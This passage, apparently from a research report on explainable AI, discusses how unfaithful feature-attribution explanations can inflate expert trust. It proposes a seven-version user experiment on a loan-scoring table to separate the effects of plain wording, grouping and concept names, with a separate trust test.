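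Experts are right to reject a model when a faithful explanation shows that it relies on the wrong part of an X-ray. But an unfaithful explanation gives little evidence about the model, so whether it matches a doctor's expectations should not affect their trust. The doctors still trusted the model 1.11 points more when an unfaithful explanation highlighted the area they expected.

These were invented explanations of images, and real explanations seldom come with a faithfulness score, but people seem to read tabular explanations in a similar way. In *EUCA* (2021), participants who saw a bar chart of important features checked an AI's decision by comparing the ranking with their own judgement.

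This makes a taxonomy risky, because it replaces columns with concepts that experts already connect with the decision. A loan officer who would object to a model that scores applicants by postcode might approve it if an unfaithful explanation attributed its scores to "payment record".

### Separating the knowledge from simpler wording

Recent studies do not settle whether the domain knowledge itself helps. The user studies of Bayer and colleagues' manufacturing system and of MetaExplainer collected ratings of explanations, as did Dwiyanti and colleagues' comparison of SHAP charts with generated text. In that comparison, some participants particularly valued reading the text in their own language, and experts wanted it to be short, but neither preference concerns domain knowledge.

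Plain column names may also account for much of the benefit. Participants who tested *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) on artificial data suggested that the explanations would be much easier to understand with meaningful feature names and a realistic scenario, both of which a bank could provide without a taxonomy.

An experiment on the ten-column loan table could separate these effects by randomly giving each participant one of seven versions:

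| Version | What participants see | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No explanation | – | – |
| 2 | Ten attributions with the original codes | 1 | Having an explanation |
| 3 | The same ten with plain names | 2 | Plain wording |
| 4 | Only the three largest, with plain names | 3 | Shorter text |
| 5 | Random groups of columns, headed "Group 1", "Group 2" and so on | 3 | Grouping of any kind |
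| 6 | The taxonomy's groups, with the same neutral headings | 5 | Knowing which columns belong together |
| 7 | The taxonomy's groups, headed "Finances", "Payment record" and so on | 6 | The concept names |

Versions 5 to 7 need the same number of groups, the same group sizes and the same attribution method. Each version should list the columns in every group by their plain names and show RISK_IX separately. The researcher should use several random groupings and repeat the experiment with several models, so that the result does not depend on one grouping or one model.

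The main outcome should be how often participants correctly predict the model's decisions on new applicants, including some whose decisions are surprising. Time and ratings are also useful measures. The experiment needs about 900 independent answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 85% correct. It would need more if each person gives several answers, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

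Trust needs a separate test, in which participants decide whether to follow a model that is sometimes wrong. If an explanation makes people follow the model in 80% of cases instead of 60%, both when the model is right and when it is wrong, the explanation has not helped them recognise mistakes.

Half the participants who see versions 6 and 7 in this test should get deliberately unfaithful explanations that attribute the effect of RISK_IX to payment record. If the concept names raise trust as much for these explanations as for the faithful ones, the bank should not count the extra trust as a benefit.
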